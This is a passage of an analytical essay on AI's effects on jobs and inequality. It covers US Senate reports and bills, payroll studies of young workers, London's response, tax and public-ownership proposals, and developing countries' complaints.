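Sanders is the senior minority member of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, known as HELP. In October 2025 his staff published the Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), which warns that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. They reached the number in four steps:

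1. They took the federal government's O*NET database, which breaks occupations down into tasks. It had detailed lists for 774 occupations, with 15,638 tasks in all.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, what AI and machines would be able to do within ten years. For each task, the model chose between no automation, automation with a human in the loop, partial automation and full automation.
3. They combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced.
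4. They multiplied the percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results, which came to 97 million.

The weakest part of this calculation is the conversion of tasks into jobs. Suppose 100,000 people work in an occupation with four equally important tasks, and machines learn to do two of them. The occupation would score 50%, which the calculation converts into 50,000 lost jobs. But everyone does all four tasks, so the machines can't fully replace anybody. Employers might keep half the workers to do the remaining tasks full time, keep everyone and sell twice as much, or let each person spend longer with customers. The choice depends on wages, the price of the machines and how much more customers want to buy, none of which the calculation includes.

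The ratings are also only estimates that a language model, GPT-4.1, generated from descriptions of tasks, without special information about future costs such as the price of a kitchen robot in 2035. The results include the loss of 89% of fast food and counter jobs, 64% of accountants' jobs and 40% of registered nurses' jobs. The staff put the fast food losses at 3,310,372, but that figure is less precise than it looks because it is a guessed percentage multiplied by a count of jobs. Total losses would be nearly two thirds of the jobs in the official 2023 count.

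The staff acknowledge that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and call the result one possible future, in which corporations push ahead aggressively. They don't subtract new jobs from the losses because, they argue, a factory worker who loses her job can't learn to code for a living if AI takes the coding job too. This may be right, but the calculation assumes it and so can't be evidence for it.

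The 97 million figure is therefore a language model's estimate that machines could do a large part of today's paid work within a decade, not a forecast of unemployment.

The report has better evidence about companies' motives. The self-driving truck company Kodiak listed rising driver wages as part of "the problem" in an investor presentation. Amazon's chief executive told staff he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce. The report sets his statement beside the 27,000 people Amazon had laid off since 2022, but he was talking about the next few years, so the statement doesn't show that AI caused those layoffs.

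### The argument from history

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, accepts that AI will displace workers but rejects the idea that there will be fewer jobs as a result. "The historical record says that that is absolutely not true," he told Fox Business in February 2026. He argued that new technologies, from the printing press to the internet, disrupted industries but created more jobs than they destroyed. He wants government to retrain displaced workers and maintain a safety net for those who "fall through the cracks".

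A milder version of this view appears in the US Commerce Department's *AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued at a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on September 2. Signatories pledge to put workers "at the heart of this AI-driven transformation" and to invest in training "on a voluntary basis", but the Compact sets no funding amount or deadline. Obernolte speaks of displacement, whereas the Compact doesn't mention layoffs or unemployment and refers only to "evolving labor demands across sectors". It offers workers who lose their jobs to AI no income support while they retrain.

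Obernolte's argument has held up over the long run so far, since two centuries of machinery have not left most people without work. But it concerns the total number of jobs, and a displaced worker may not live to see the long run. The power loom helped make Britain rich, but many handloom weavers spent the rest of their lives in poverty.

The recent record is also less encouraging than he suggests. The HELP staff cite research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that from 1987 to 2016 automation displaced American labor faster than new kinds of work made up for it. Total employment still grew by tens of millions in those years, so the effect showed up in pay rather than in mass unemployment. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50% to 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to the falling relative wages of workers who did routine tasks in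 industries that were automating quickly.

### What would have to differ this time

Earlier machines could do only some kinds of work. A loom could weave but couldn't keep accounts, so people who lost work to one machine could move to work that no machine could do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, credit the "generality of human capability" for continued employment and rising wages in earlier waves of technology. The comparison with those waves would fail if AI became as general as people are, and could learn each new job as soon as it appeared and do it for less than a person could live on. Some human work would probably survive even then, because computing power is limited and many patients prefer a human nurse, but it might not pay well.

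The analogy could also fail because of speed, even if new jobs eventually outnumber the old ones. If 1% of workers lose their jobs to AI each year and take three months to find another, about 0.25% of the workforce is unemployed for this reason at any time. If 5% lose their jobs each year and need two years to find another, the share is about 9%. The second economy might have plenty of jobs in the end, but it would be in a severe slump until then.

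The effect on jobs also depends on demand. Suppose AI doubles what each designer can produce and the price of a design falls by half. Employment of designers rises by 50% if customers then buy three times as many designs, but falls by 25% if they buy only one and a half times as many. Both outcomes have occurred, in different industries. The whole economy would lose jobs only if people spent their savings from cheaper designs on other things that also need very little human labor.

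Each of these conditions could hold, but none follows from AI's ability to do many tasks. Whether leaders cite history or dismiss it, they should explain why they think AI will or won't leave people other work to move to.

### Fewer young people getting hired

Payroll records show what has happened so far, though they can't settle what will happen in ten years. In the best-known study, the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a payroll provider. They sorted occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers had held steady. The estimate adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, so job cuts across a struggling company would not count as evidence about AI.

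The August 2026 version tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month through June 2026 and uses a simpler comparison. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore employ 19% fewer young people than they would if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed in 2022). The same method gives a gap of 15% for July 2025, so the gap widened by four percentage points in less than a year. The earlier figure of 16% is not comparable because it comes from a different method.

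Like the HELP staff, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues relied partly on a language model's ratings of tasks, but they used the ratings only to sort occupations and then counted real workers. Employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample over the period, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the counts don't show mass replacement. Employment losses among young people came mainly from employers hiring fewer of them, rather than from more of them losing their jobs. These losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the work themselves.

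Economists disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis flawed, and Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) points out that the job market for young workers began to worsen before ChatGPT became widely available, as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Expensive borrowing makes companies cautious, and it is easier to leave a junior post empty than to fire someone. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment generally but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. They have since added that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. This answers the interest-rate explanation well, but not every alternative. They also report that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before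 ChatGPT, and that the pattern is weaker in national surveys. They present their results as descriptive, not as proof of cause.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no clear effect. They used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work. Graduate unemployment is always higher in summer, so they compared the rate with earlier summers, and with the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. It had not risen significantly in any of these comparisons. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

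Both studies could be right. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from Brynjolfsson's count of exposed jobs, but Fairlie and Wu count her as employed. A household survey also covers far fewer young graduates than a payroll company's records do, so it can miss a modest change.

Other research in 2026 mostly falls between the two. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland) found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers there were taking longer to find new jobs, but were not losing jobs faster. *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso 2026, Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond) found that less exposed workers accounted for about half of the national fall in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs. It calls AI exposure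 "an important but not dominant factor".

White-collar employment shows the same slow hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The evidence is firmer that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the decline.

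So far, the evidence fits a difficult start for young people in some occupations much better than Warren's image of workers returning from lunch to find their jobs gone. But the trend is getting worse and AI is improving quickly, so the 2026 figures are only limited reassurance about 2030.

### Making employers say why

Several legislators who use the jobs framing want better information first. In November 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in the US Senate. The bill would require federal agencies, publicly traded companies and some private ones to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the technology careers site Built In. They would report workers laid off or hired because of AI, workers retrained, and vacancies left unfilled for reasons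 substantially related to AI, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026). The department would publish the totals.

The item about vacancies is the most valuable because the harm so far has come through hiring, which a count of layoffs would miss. It is also the hardest to report honestly, because a manager who leaves a post empty may be thinking about AI, a weak sales forecast and a tight budget at once.

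Hawley already seems sure of AI's effect on jobs. In a press release from Senator Mark Warner (2025), Hawley said that AI was "already replacing American workers" and that experts projected unemployment of 10% to 20% within five years. That range matches a warning Dario Amodei gave in May 2025. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who introduced a House version in June 2026 with colleagues from both parties, said only that "we don't yet know when, how or to what extent" AI will change work. Her uncertainty is the stronger reason for the bill, because the reports would be less necessary if the effects were already known.

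Some state governments have tried the simpler step of asking employers whether AI is a reason for their layoffs. Federal and state laws known as WARN acts require large employers to give notice before mass layoffs. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that New York added a question about AI to its notices in 2025. A year later, no employer had cited AI as a reason. Connecticut introduced a similar requirement in October 2026, and California's will take effect in July 2027.

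New York's result contrasts with a national count by Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. It found that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. Companies have reasons to give different explanations to different audiences. Investors may reward a chief executive who says that AI is making the firm efficient, while telling a state labor department that AI caused layoffs may bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, thinks AI has been a convenient scapegoat for downsizing. Neither count measures how many jobs AI has ended.

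Surveys of workers have problems too, because workers can't report losing jobs that employers never advertised. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that about 3% of 1,250 American workers said in a YouGov survey that they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion.

A better method is to link surveys of companies' AI use to their actual hiring and wages, which avoids asking about motives. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center proposed this at a Senate hearing, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). She also wanted employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file. Researchers could then compare similar firms with and without AI. The comparison could still mislead, because firms that adopt AI may have been growing or shrinking anyway. A bill from senators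 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, would adopt part of the idea by adding questions about AI to federal surveys. It would also make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

### Training, benefits and taxes

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the bills in Congress focus on training. Training is popular because it suits both employers and workers and doesn't require anyone to slow AI down. It works if there are vacancies at the end of the course. If AI is reducing the number of junior analysts that banks want, a course in financial analysis will produce better-qualified applicants for a shrinking number of posts.

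Witnesses at the Senate hearing raised the less obvious problem that people learn much of a job by doing its simpler parts, which AI is good at. Justin Heck of the advocacy group Opportunity@Work warned that a company could make itself more efficient while "dismantling the pipeline that produces its own future supervisors and managers". Classroom training doesn't easily replace three years of supervised work. Apprenticeships and subsidized first jobs come closer. Hickenlooper has said he is working on a bill that would include apprenticeships.

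Compensation is the obvious remedy for people training can't help. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumps. This would be valuable in a sudden wave of layoffs. But American unemployment insurance generally covers only people who lost a job after earning enough to qualify. A 22-year-old who can't get a first job usually receives nothing, so the proposal would miss many in the group for which evidence of harm is strongest.

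Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would combine the two remedies. In *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), his office describes a federal trust fund for workers, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI. According to endorsements in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), the money would go to job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net.

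Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and wants a "robot tax". The HELP staff describe it as an excise tax on AI and automation, while his press release calls it a tax on corporations that replace workers with machines. A hospital that bought AI to read more scans with the same staff would pay the first tax but not the second. To collect the second, officials would have to decide why each job ended. Either tax would also have conflicting aims, because the more it persuades companies to keep their workers, the less money it raises for the unemployed.

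The HELP staff's plan to end fast tax write-offs for equipment avoids the problem of defining a robot. They cite a study that found the tax code favors spending on automation over workers, and they say ending the write-offs would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. But it would also make tractors and hospital scanners more expensive, along with AI.

The staff also want a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, which would share out the remaining work. A company that pays the same weekly wage for 32 hours instead of 40 pays 25% more per hour. It can afford this if AI has raised output per hour by 25%. Otherwise, the extra cost is one more reason to replace people. Other proposals in the report would give workers company stock, which affects who owns the gains from AI more than who has a job.

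Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, thinks cash is the wrong priority. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that when employers compete for workers, people can demand better wages and conditions, which a benefit check can't achieve. His plan would also suit the young people who have never been hired. But it would be expensive, and a laid-off programmer may not want to become a caregiver, or may not be good at it.

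### London's warning and its budget

Sadiq Khan, the Labour mayor of London, gave one of the starkest warnings outside the United States. In a speech at Mansion House in January 2026, he said that AI could become "a weapon of mass destruction of jobs" if its development went unchecked, according to The Independent's *Sadiq Khan warns AI could become 'weapon of mass destruction of jobs'*. A preview of the speech from the Aberdeen & Grampian Chamber of Commerce quotes him as arguing that without action "old roles will disappear faster than new ones are created". This is a careful, direct reply to arguments like Obernolte's, because it could be true even if new jobs eventually outnumber the old. London is unusually vulnerable because so many of its people work in finance, professional services and the creative industries.

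Khan proposed much milder remedies than his metaphor suggested. Computer Weekly's *Mayor of London Sadiq Khan calls for urgent action* reports that he announced a taskforce and free AI training. In July the taskforce concluded that a "jobs apocalypse" was not inevitable, and the Mayor of London's *Mayor backs £30m investment to help London shape the future of work* (2026) announced funding for its recommendations. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, about £10.5 million will support some 6,000 young people who are not in work, education or training, which comes to about £1,750 each. Another £7.3 million will fund careers programs in schools and colleges, and £12 million will help small businesses adopt AI.

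Khan described mass replacement of workers but funded a transition, and 40% of the money is for speeding up adoption of the technology he had compared to a weapon. This may reflect the limits of his office rather than hypocrisy. A mayor can't ban layoffs or rewrite the tax code, and the taskforce suggested asking the national government for more control over AI policy. Help for small firms may also keep some of them in business. But a listener who believed the speech would have expected a larger response, which is a reason to check a leader's budget before deciding which version of the jobs framing they hold.

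### When the software is the boss

The claim that AI makes work worse could be true even if AI never eliminated a job, so studies of employment can't test it. A warehouse may employ just as many people after its software starts setting the pace of work, and a call center may pay the same wages after it starts scoring every conversation. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues looked at base pay and found that most of the adjustment came through employment rather than pay, but payroll records don't measure stress or surveillance.

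It also leads to rules that governments can adopt without a forecast. California's layoff-notice law was one of four workplace AI bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed. Lorena Gonzalez, head of the state's federation of unions, said the bills would begin to "ensure human control over this technology" and limit surveillance. Connecticut's new law requires companies to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, wants a human to make the final decision on every firing and document the reason. A manager could comply by approving 200 of the software's recommendations in an afternoon, so such a rule would protect workers only if the manager has the time and authority to disagree.

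Unions have won some protections through bargaining. The HELP staff describe an agreement for video game testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary, that commits the company to using AI in ways that help workers without harming them. Dockworkers on both American coasts negotiated contracts that protect them from being replaced by automation, so collective bargaining can address both the quality of work and the number of jobs. But only about 9% of American workers belonged to a union in 2024, and a young person who has not yet found a job has no employer to bargain with.

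## Inequality as the problem

Politicians who frame AI as an inequality problem object to who owns it, who receives the money it makes and who decides how companies build and use it. These objections could still be valid if everyone who lost a job to AI quickly found another at the same pay.

Suppose a country produces $100 billion of goods and services a year. Workers receive $60 billion in wages, and the owners of businesses, machines and land receive $40 billion. Firms then adopt AI, output rises to $130 billion, nobody loses a job and total wages rise to $63 billion. Workers are 5% better off on average. But owners now receive $67 billion, about two thirds more than before. They have taken 90% of the gain, and labor's share of income has fallen from 60% to 48%. Supporters of AI can truthfully emphasize the rise in wages, while opponents emphasize how much of the gain went to owners.

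Whether this is a problem depends partly on values. People who care only about workers' living standards should welcome the change, but those who think great wealth buys political influence have a reason to object even though wages rose.

The effect on inequality also depends on who owns the capital. If every citizen held an equal share of the country's capital, the extra $27 billion would reach everybody equally, but ownership is far more concentrated than pay. The Gini coefficient measures concentration on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. For the United States, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies.

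### Workers, citizens and "oligarchs"

American politicians criticize AI's owners because workers may get too little of the money from AI and because citizens have no vote on decisions that affect them. A policy can address just one of these complaints, as a yearly check from AI profits would for the first and a public veto over dangerous products would for the second.

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 essay for The New York Times, Sanders objects to both the wealth and the political power of the industry's leaders, whom he calls "Big Tech oligarchs". His main argument is that the public should share in the proceeds because companies trained their models on books, songs, journalism and computer code that millions of people had made, mostly without asking or paying them.

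Sanders argues that the public is entitled to half of each AI company because AI was built on "the collective knowledge of humanity". This argument would hold even if AI never eliminated a job. But engineers and investors contributed too, and Sanders doesn't show why the public's share should be half rather than 5% or 80%. If contributing to that knowledge creates a claim, Brazilians and Nigerians have one as well, but his plan would pay only people in America.

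The data center moratorium bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders announced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, makes fair distribution a condition for resuming construction. According to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), safeguards would first have to ensure, among other things, that the economic gains "benefit workers, not just the wealthy owners of Big Tech". That condition is hard to test, because a future administration could decide that the 5% gain for workers in the example above is enough to meet it.

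Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, describes a similar danger in conservative language. In a September 2025 speech that UnHerd (2025) covered, he warned that AI would create a "caste system", with truckers, cashiers and entry-level professionals at the bottom and "tech barons" at the top. In 2026 he told a gala held by American Compass, a conservative think tank, that AI left to itself would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen". He urged Republicans to be the party of "the worker and the family and the small town" instead of "the party of the boardroom".

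Sanders and Hawley disagree more about why concentrated power is wrong than about whether it is coming. Sanders objects that nobody elected the billionaires, while Hawley sees a breach of a moral covenant on which he believes God founded the republic. At the gala, Hawley also blamed the technology itself, which in Stone's terms is closer to a mechanical cause than to Sanders's account of named men taking what wasn't theirs. A voter persuaded by Sanders might want to take the companies' shares, while one persuaded by Hawley might care more about protecting family life and work from the technology, whoever owns it.

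### Pay gaps and wealth gaps

AI could narrow the gap in pay while widening the gap in wealth. This is the main finding of *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025). Politicians often speak of inequality without separating the two. The paper uses a British survey of household finances covering 28,588 workers, and counts an occupation as exposed if AI could do a large share of its tasks. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income were in exposed occupations, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. The high earners also owned the most wealth and kept more of it in assets such as company shares, which would gain value if AI made capital more profitable.

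They then built a model of the economy in which AI takes over tasks. People who did those tasks earn less, capital earns more, and higher productivity raises wages generally. The Gini coefficient for wages fell by 1.73 points on a 100-point scale, while the one for wealth rose by 7.18 points. When they applied the model to the earlier automation of routine work, the wage coefficient rose by 2.05 points and the wealth coefficient by 6.89. In the AI case, a senior accountant may lose part of her salary but make some of it back on her investments, whereas a cleaner gets a small raise and has no investments.

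The result for pay depends on how AI affects highly paid jobs. Many of these jobs involve judgment or personal responsibility, so AI may make the people in them more productive instead of replacing them. When Rockall and her colleagues allowed for this, high earners lost less, low earners gained less or lost, and the pay gap narrowed less, if at all. The wealth gap still widened markedly. The baseline also assumes that AI will spread about as far as earlier automation did, so it isn't a forecast for AI that can do most jobs.

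Other models predict wider pay gaps. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into those who complement AI and those it can replace. The wage of replaceable workers follows the price of AI. If software can translate a document for $5, a human translator can't charge $50 for the same quality, and the translator's rate falls whenever the software gets cheaper. While AI is spreading, the pay gap in this model doesn't depend on how many workers are in each group. Retraining would therefore help the translators who change occupation but wouldn't raise the pay of those who stay.

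*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) reaches a similar result by simulation. It creates artificial workers from Chinese social data, uses language models to make their decisions, and exposes them to repeated advances in AI. The gap in average pay between the top and bottom tenths kept growing in 30 runs, and subsidies for low earners' education only partly offset it. This is weaker evidence than a study of real workers, because language models may misrepresent how low-paid workers behave in the same way in every run.

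The effect on wealth is more predictable because there are so few owners, but much of this wealth depends on investors' expectations of large future profits. Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Growiec and his colleagues suspect that AI companies are deliberately charging low prices to grow quickly. If so, investors are subsidizing customers for now. But they also cite one study which found that AI development had lowered labor's share of income across European regions.

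In their own model, the long-run outcome depends on whether some essential tasks still require a person. Production needs both physical capital, such as machines and computer chips, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. When two things are both necessary, the scarcer one earns more. If people remain essential for some tasks, human thinking becomes the scarce input as AI becomes plentiful. Wages then keep a stable share of income, and inequality rises for a time before falling back toward its earlier level.

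In a model by Growiec and his colleagues, labor's share of income falls toward zero if AI can do every essential task. The share going to companies that make AI software also falls toward zero, because software can be copied onto every available chip almost at once, while chips and robots take time and materials to build. In the end, nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital. The model leaves out the details of markets and people's preferences, so it shows the direction of change but not its timing. If the model is right, Sanders's essay is aimed partly at the wrong owners, because the lasting fortunes would come more from data centers, chips and robots than from chatbots.

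### Rich countries and poor countries

The income example looks worse for a country that imports its AI. If foreigners own the AI and collect the extra $27 billion, the country's output still rises by 30%, but its people's income rises by only 3%. Its finance minister could report record growth that most people there had hardly noticed.

Leaders of developing countries made this complaint throughout 2026, and usually added that they had too little influence over the rules. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil said that "a handful of conglomerates" were appropriating his citizens' data without returning equivalent income, according to Tech Policy Press. When few people control the algorithms and infrastructure, he said, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". His argument resembles Sanders's about books and songs,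 except that the people who supplied the data live in a different country from the companies' owners and can't vote to tax them.

In *UN Secretary-General's Remarks at India-AI Impact Summit 2026*, Guterres (2026) said that AI's future could not be decided by a handful of countries or "left to the whims of a ...". He asked for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of the very largest companies. The fund would be small for its purpose. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, it would give each about $23 million, while one of the biggest AI data centers costs tens of billions.

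In July, governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, justified the meeting by arguing that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences had the least say in its rules. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The South Centre, an organization of developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) of growing dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on those countries' own data.

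The Group of 77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" in a statement delivered by Uruguay. It said the next divide would be about "the capacity to shape technology", so access to chatbots alone would not close it. The bloc asked for technology transfer, training and "voluntary" financing, and blamed no company or country for the gap. This may be partly because China was a party to the statement. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China.

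In September, speakers mentioned AI in 128 of 194 General Assembly statements, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Many of them discussed safety or growth, so the count doesn't measure concern about inequality. But IANS's *At UNGA leaders call for education, jobs to harness youth* (2026) quotes several who raised it. Jamaica's foreign minister, Kamina Johnson Smith, said AI must not "deepen old inequalities and create an entirely new global divide". President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea, a rich country with a large chip industry, also warned of deepening inequality and offered an international platform for sharing advances. Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026) reports that Lula told the assembly "techno-oligarchs" wanted neoliberalism without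 rules, in a speech that also attacked online betting and the six-day working week.

Research mostly supports the prediction of a wider gap between countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) modeled the world economy using each country's mix of industries, readiness to adopt AI, and access to data and technology. It found that AI would increase income inequality between countries, with advanced economies gaining most. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) used data on actual use and valued the time AI already saves at $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP. It found little use in developing economies outside a small group of professionals, and identified the lack of English as an official language as an obstacle. This complicates Lula's diagnosis, because foreign ownership doesn't explain why Portuguese speakers would get less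 out of a chatbot than English speakers.

### Taxing capital and computing

Most governments say they want AI's benefits to be widely shared. The US Commerce Department's AI Prosperity Compact uses almost those words, but relies on voluntary training and doesn't mention taxes or ownership. Politicians who see AI as an inequality problem think training doesn't address it, because even well-trained workers would still own no share of the AI systems.

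A tax on capital is the oldest alternative. The main objection is that it discourages investment. Rockall and her colleagues estimate the effects of a 15% capital tax in a version of their model where firms choose how much AI to adopt. The tax cuts the wage Gini by 3.4 points and the wealth Gini by 3.7 after the government has paid out the revenue, but it also cuts output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%. Firms in the model save most by automating expensive work, so the economy loses large gains when a tax discourages adoption. These results apply to one tax in one model, but they are a strong reason not to assume that governments can tax AI profits without reducing output.

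The best reply is that the damage depends on how the tax works. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on chips that will bring in $120 million. The government taxes profits at 25% but lets the company deduct the whole purchase at once. The deduction saves the company $25 million now, and the tax later takes $30 million. The company has put in $75 million and received $90 million, a return of 20%, which is the same rate it would have earned with no tax. In effect, the government pays a quarter of the costs and takes a quarter of the proceeds. This works only if the company has other profits to deduct the cost from or gets a refund. Several leading AI companies have no profits. The HELP staff's plan to end fast write-offs would remove the protection altogether.

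Heavy taxes on data centers may also lead companies to build the next ones in other countries, and multinational firms are good at reporting their profits in tax havens. An international agreement would be the most complete answer, but it would require cooperation between countries that are competing for data centers. Growiec and his colleagues mention the more modest idea of basing a company's contribution on its sales inside the country. This would be harder to avoid, because a company can move its servers abroad more easily than its customers.

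Some economists would tax AI directly, through the chips it runs on or the "tokens", the small pieces of text that models process. Growiec and his colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run, because ownership of AI software is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital. In the long run it would raise almost no revenue if income moves from software to hardware, as their model predicts. The IMF opposes special taxes on AI because they could slow productivity growth, and prefers higher taxes on capital gains and profits, according to The News International's *IMF raises concerns about rising inequality caused by AI*. General taxes are easier to administer in one respect, because officials don't need to decide which profits came from AI.

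### Public shares and dividends

A government could own part of the companies instead of taxing their profits each year. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes his bill of June 18, 2026, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A seven-member commission would manage the shares and use their voting rights to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business from the rest.

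Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5% annual dividend to pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and there are about 340 million Americans. But companies without profits can pay dividends only by borrowing or by spending their investors' money. The fund could sell shares instead, but it would gradually give up its voting power. Asked about this, Sanders told Fortune, "We will see what happens," and said that the public could not lose money on stock it had not bought. He is right in accounting terms, but families who had come to rely on the payment would still lose income if it stopped.

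Sanders cites the oil funds of Norway and Alaska as models, but his fund would begin with only AI companies. The Norwegian and Alaskan funds both invest across many industries, and Norway's invests only abroad, so that a fall in the price of oil doesn't hit the country twice.

Donald Trump has shown interest in a much gentler version of Sanders's plan. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that he said in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner of the companies. People in the industry have discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. At the valuations and payout in Sanders's plan, a 5% stake would pay each American about $100 a year, and a 1% stake about $20. Axios reports that Trump and some industry leaders think sharing the wealth would improve AI's image. A remedy from the inequality framing thus supports the promise framing, since people who own a small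 stake in AI may be less inclined to restrict it.

Critics of the Sanders bill object that it overrides property rights. Boulard (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership*, cites a complaint in the magazine Reason that companies would have to create and surrender stock regardless of what their shareholders wanted. Supporters can reply that a tax on existing shares doesn't make the next investment less profitable, which is correct if investors believe the tax will happen only once. If they expect Congress to tax shares again, they will demand higher returns or invest elsewhere.

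State favoritism is a harder problem. If the government owned half of a $1 trillion company and a safety agency ordered a delay that reduced the company's value by 10%, the public fund would lose $50 billion. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Boulard quotes, thinks the bill would leave "tech oligarchs" in control and give the government a conflict of interest. He is right about the conflict but probably goes too far on control, because a shareholder with half the votes can block the other half.

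Smaller stakes create the same conflict. When OpenAI began discussing a government stake with the Trump administration, the government would have gained an interest in whether to limit the release of the company's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The administration had already negotiated a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. That made the government Intel's largest shareholder, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, and gives officials a motive to favor Intel over its rivals. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) fears that government ownership would lead to a Chinese-style "social credit system".

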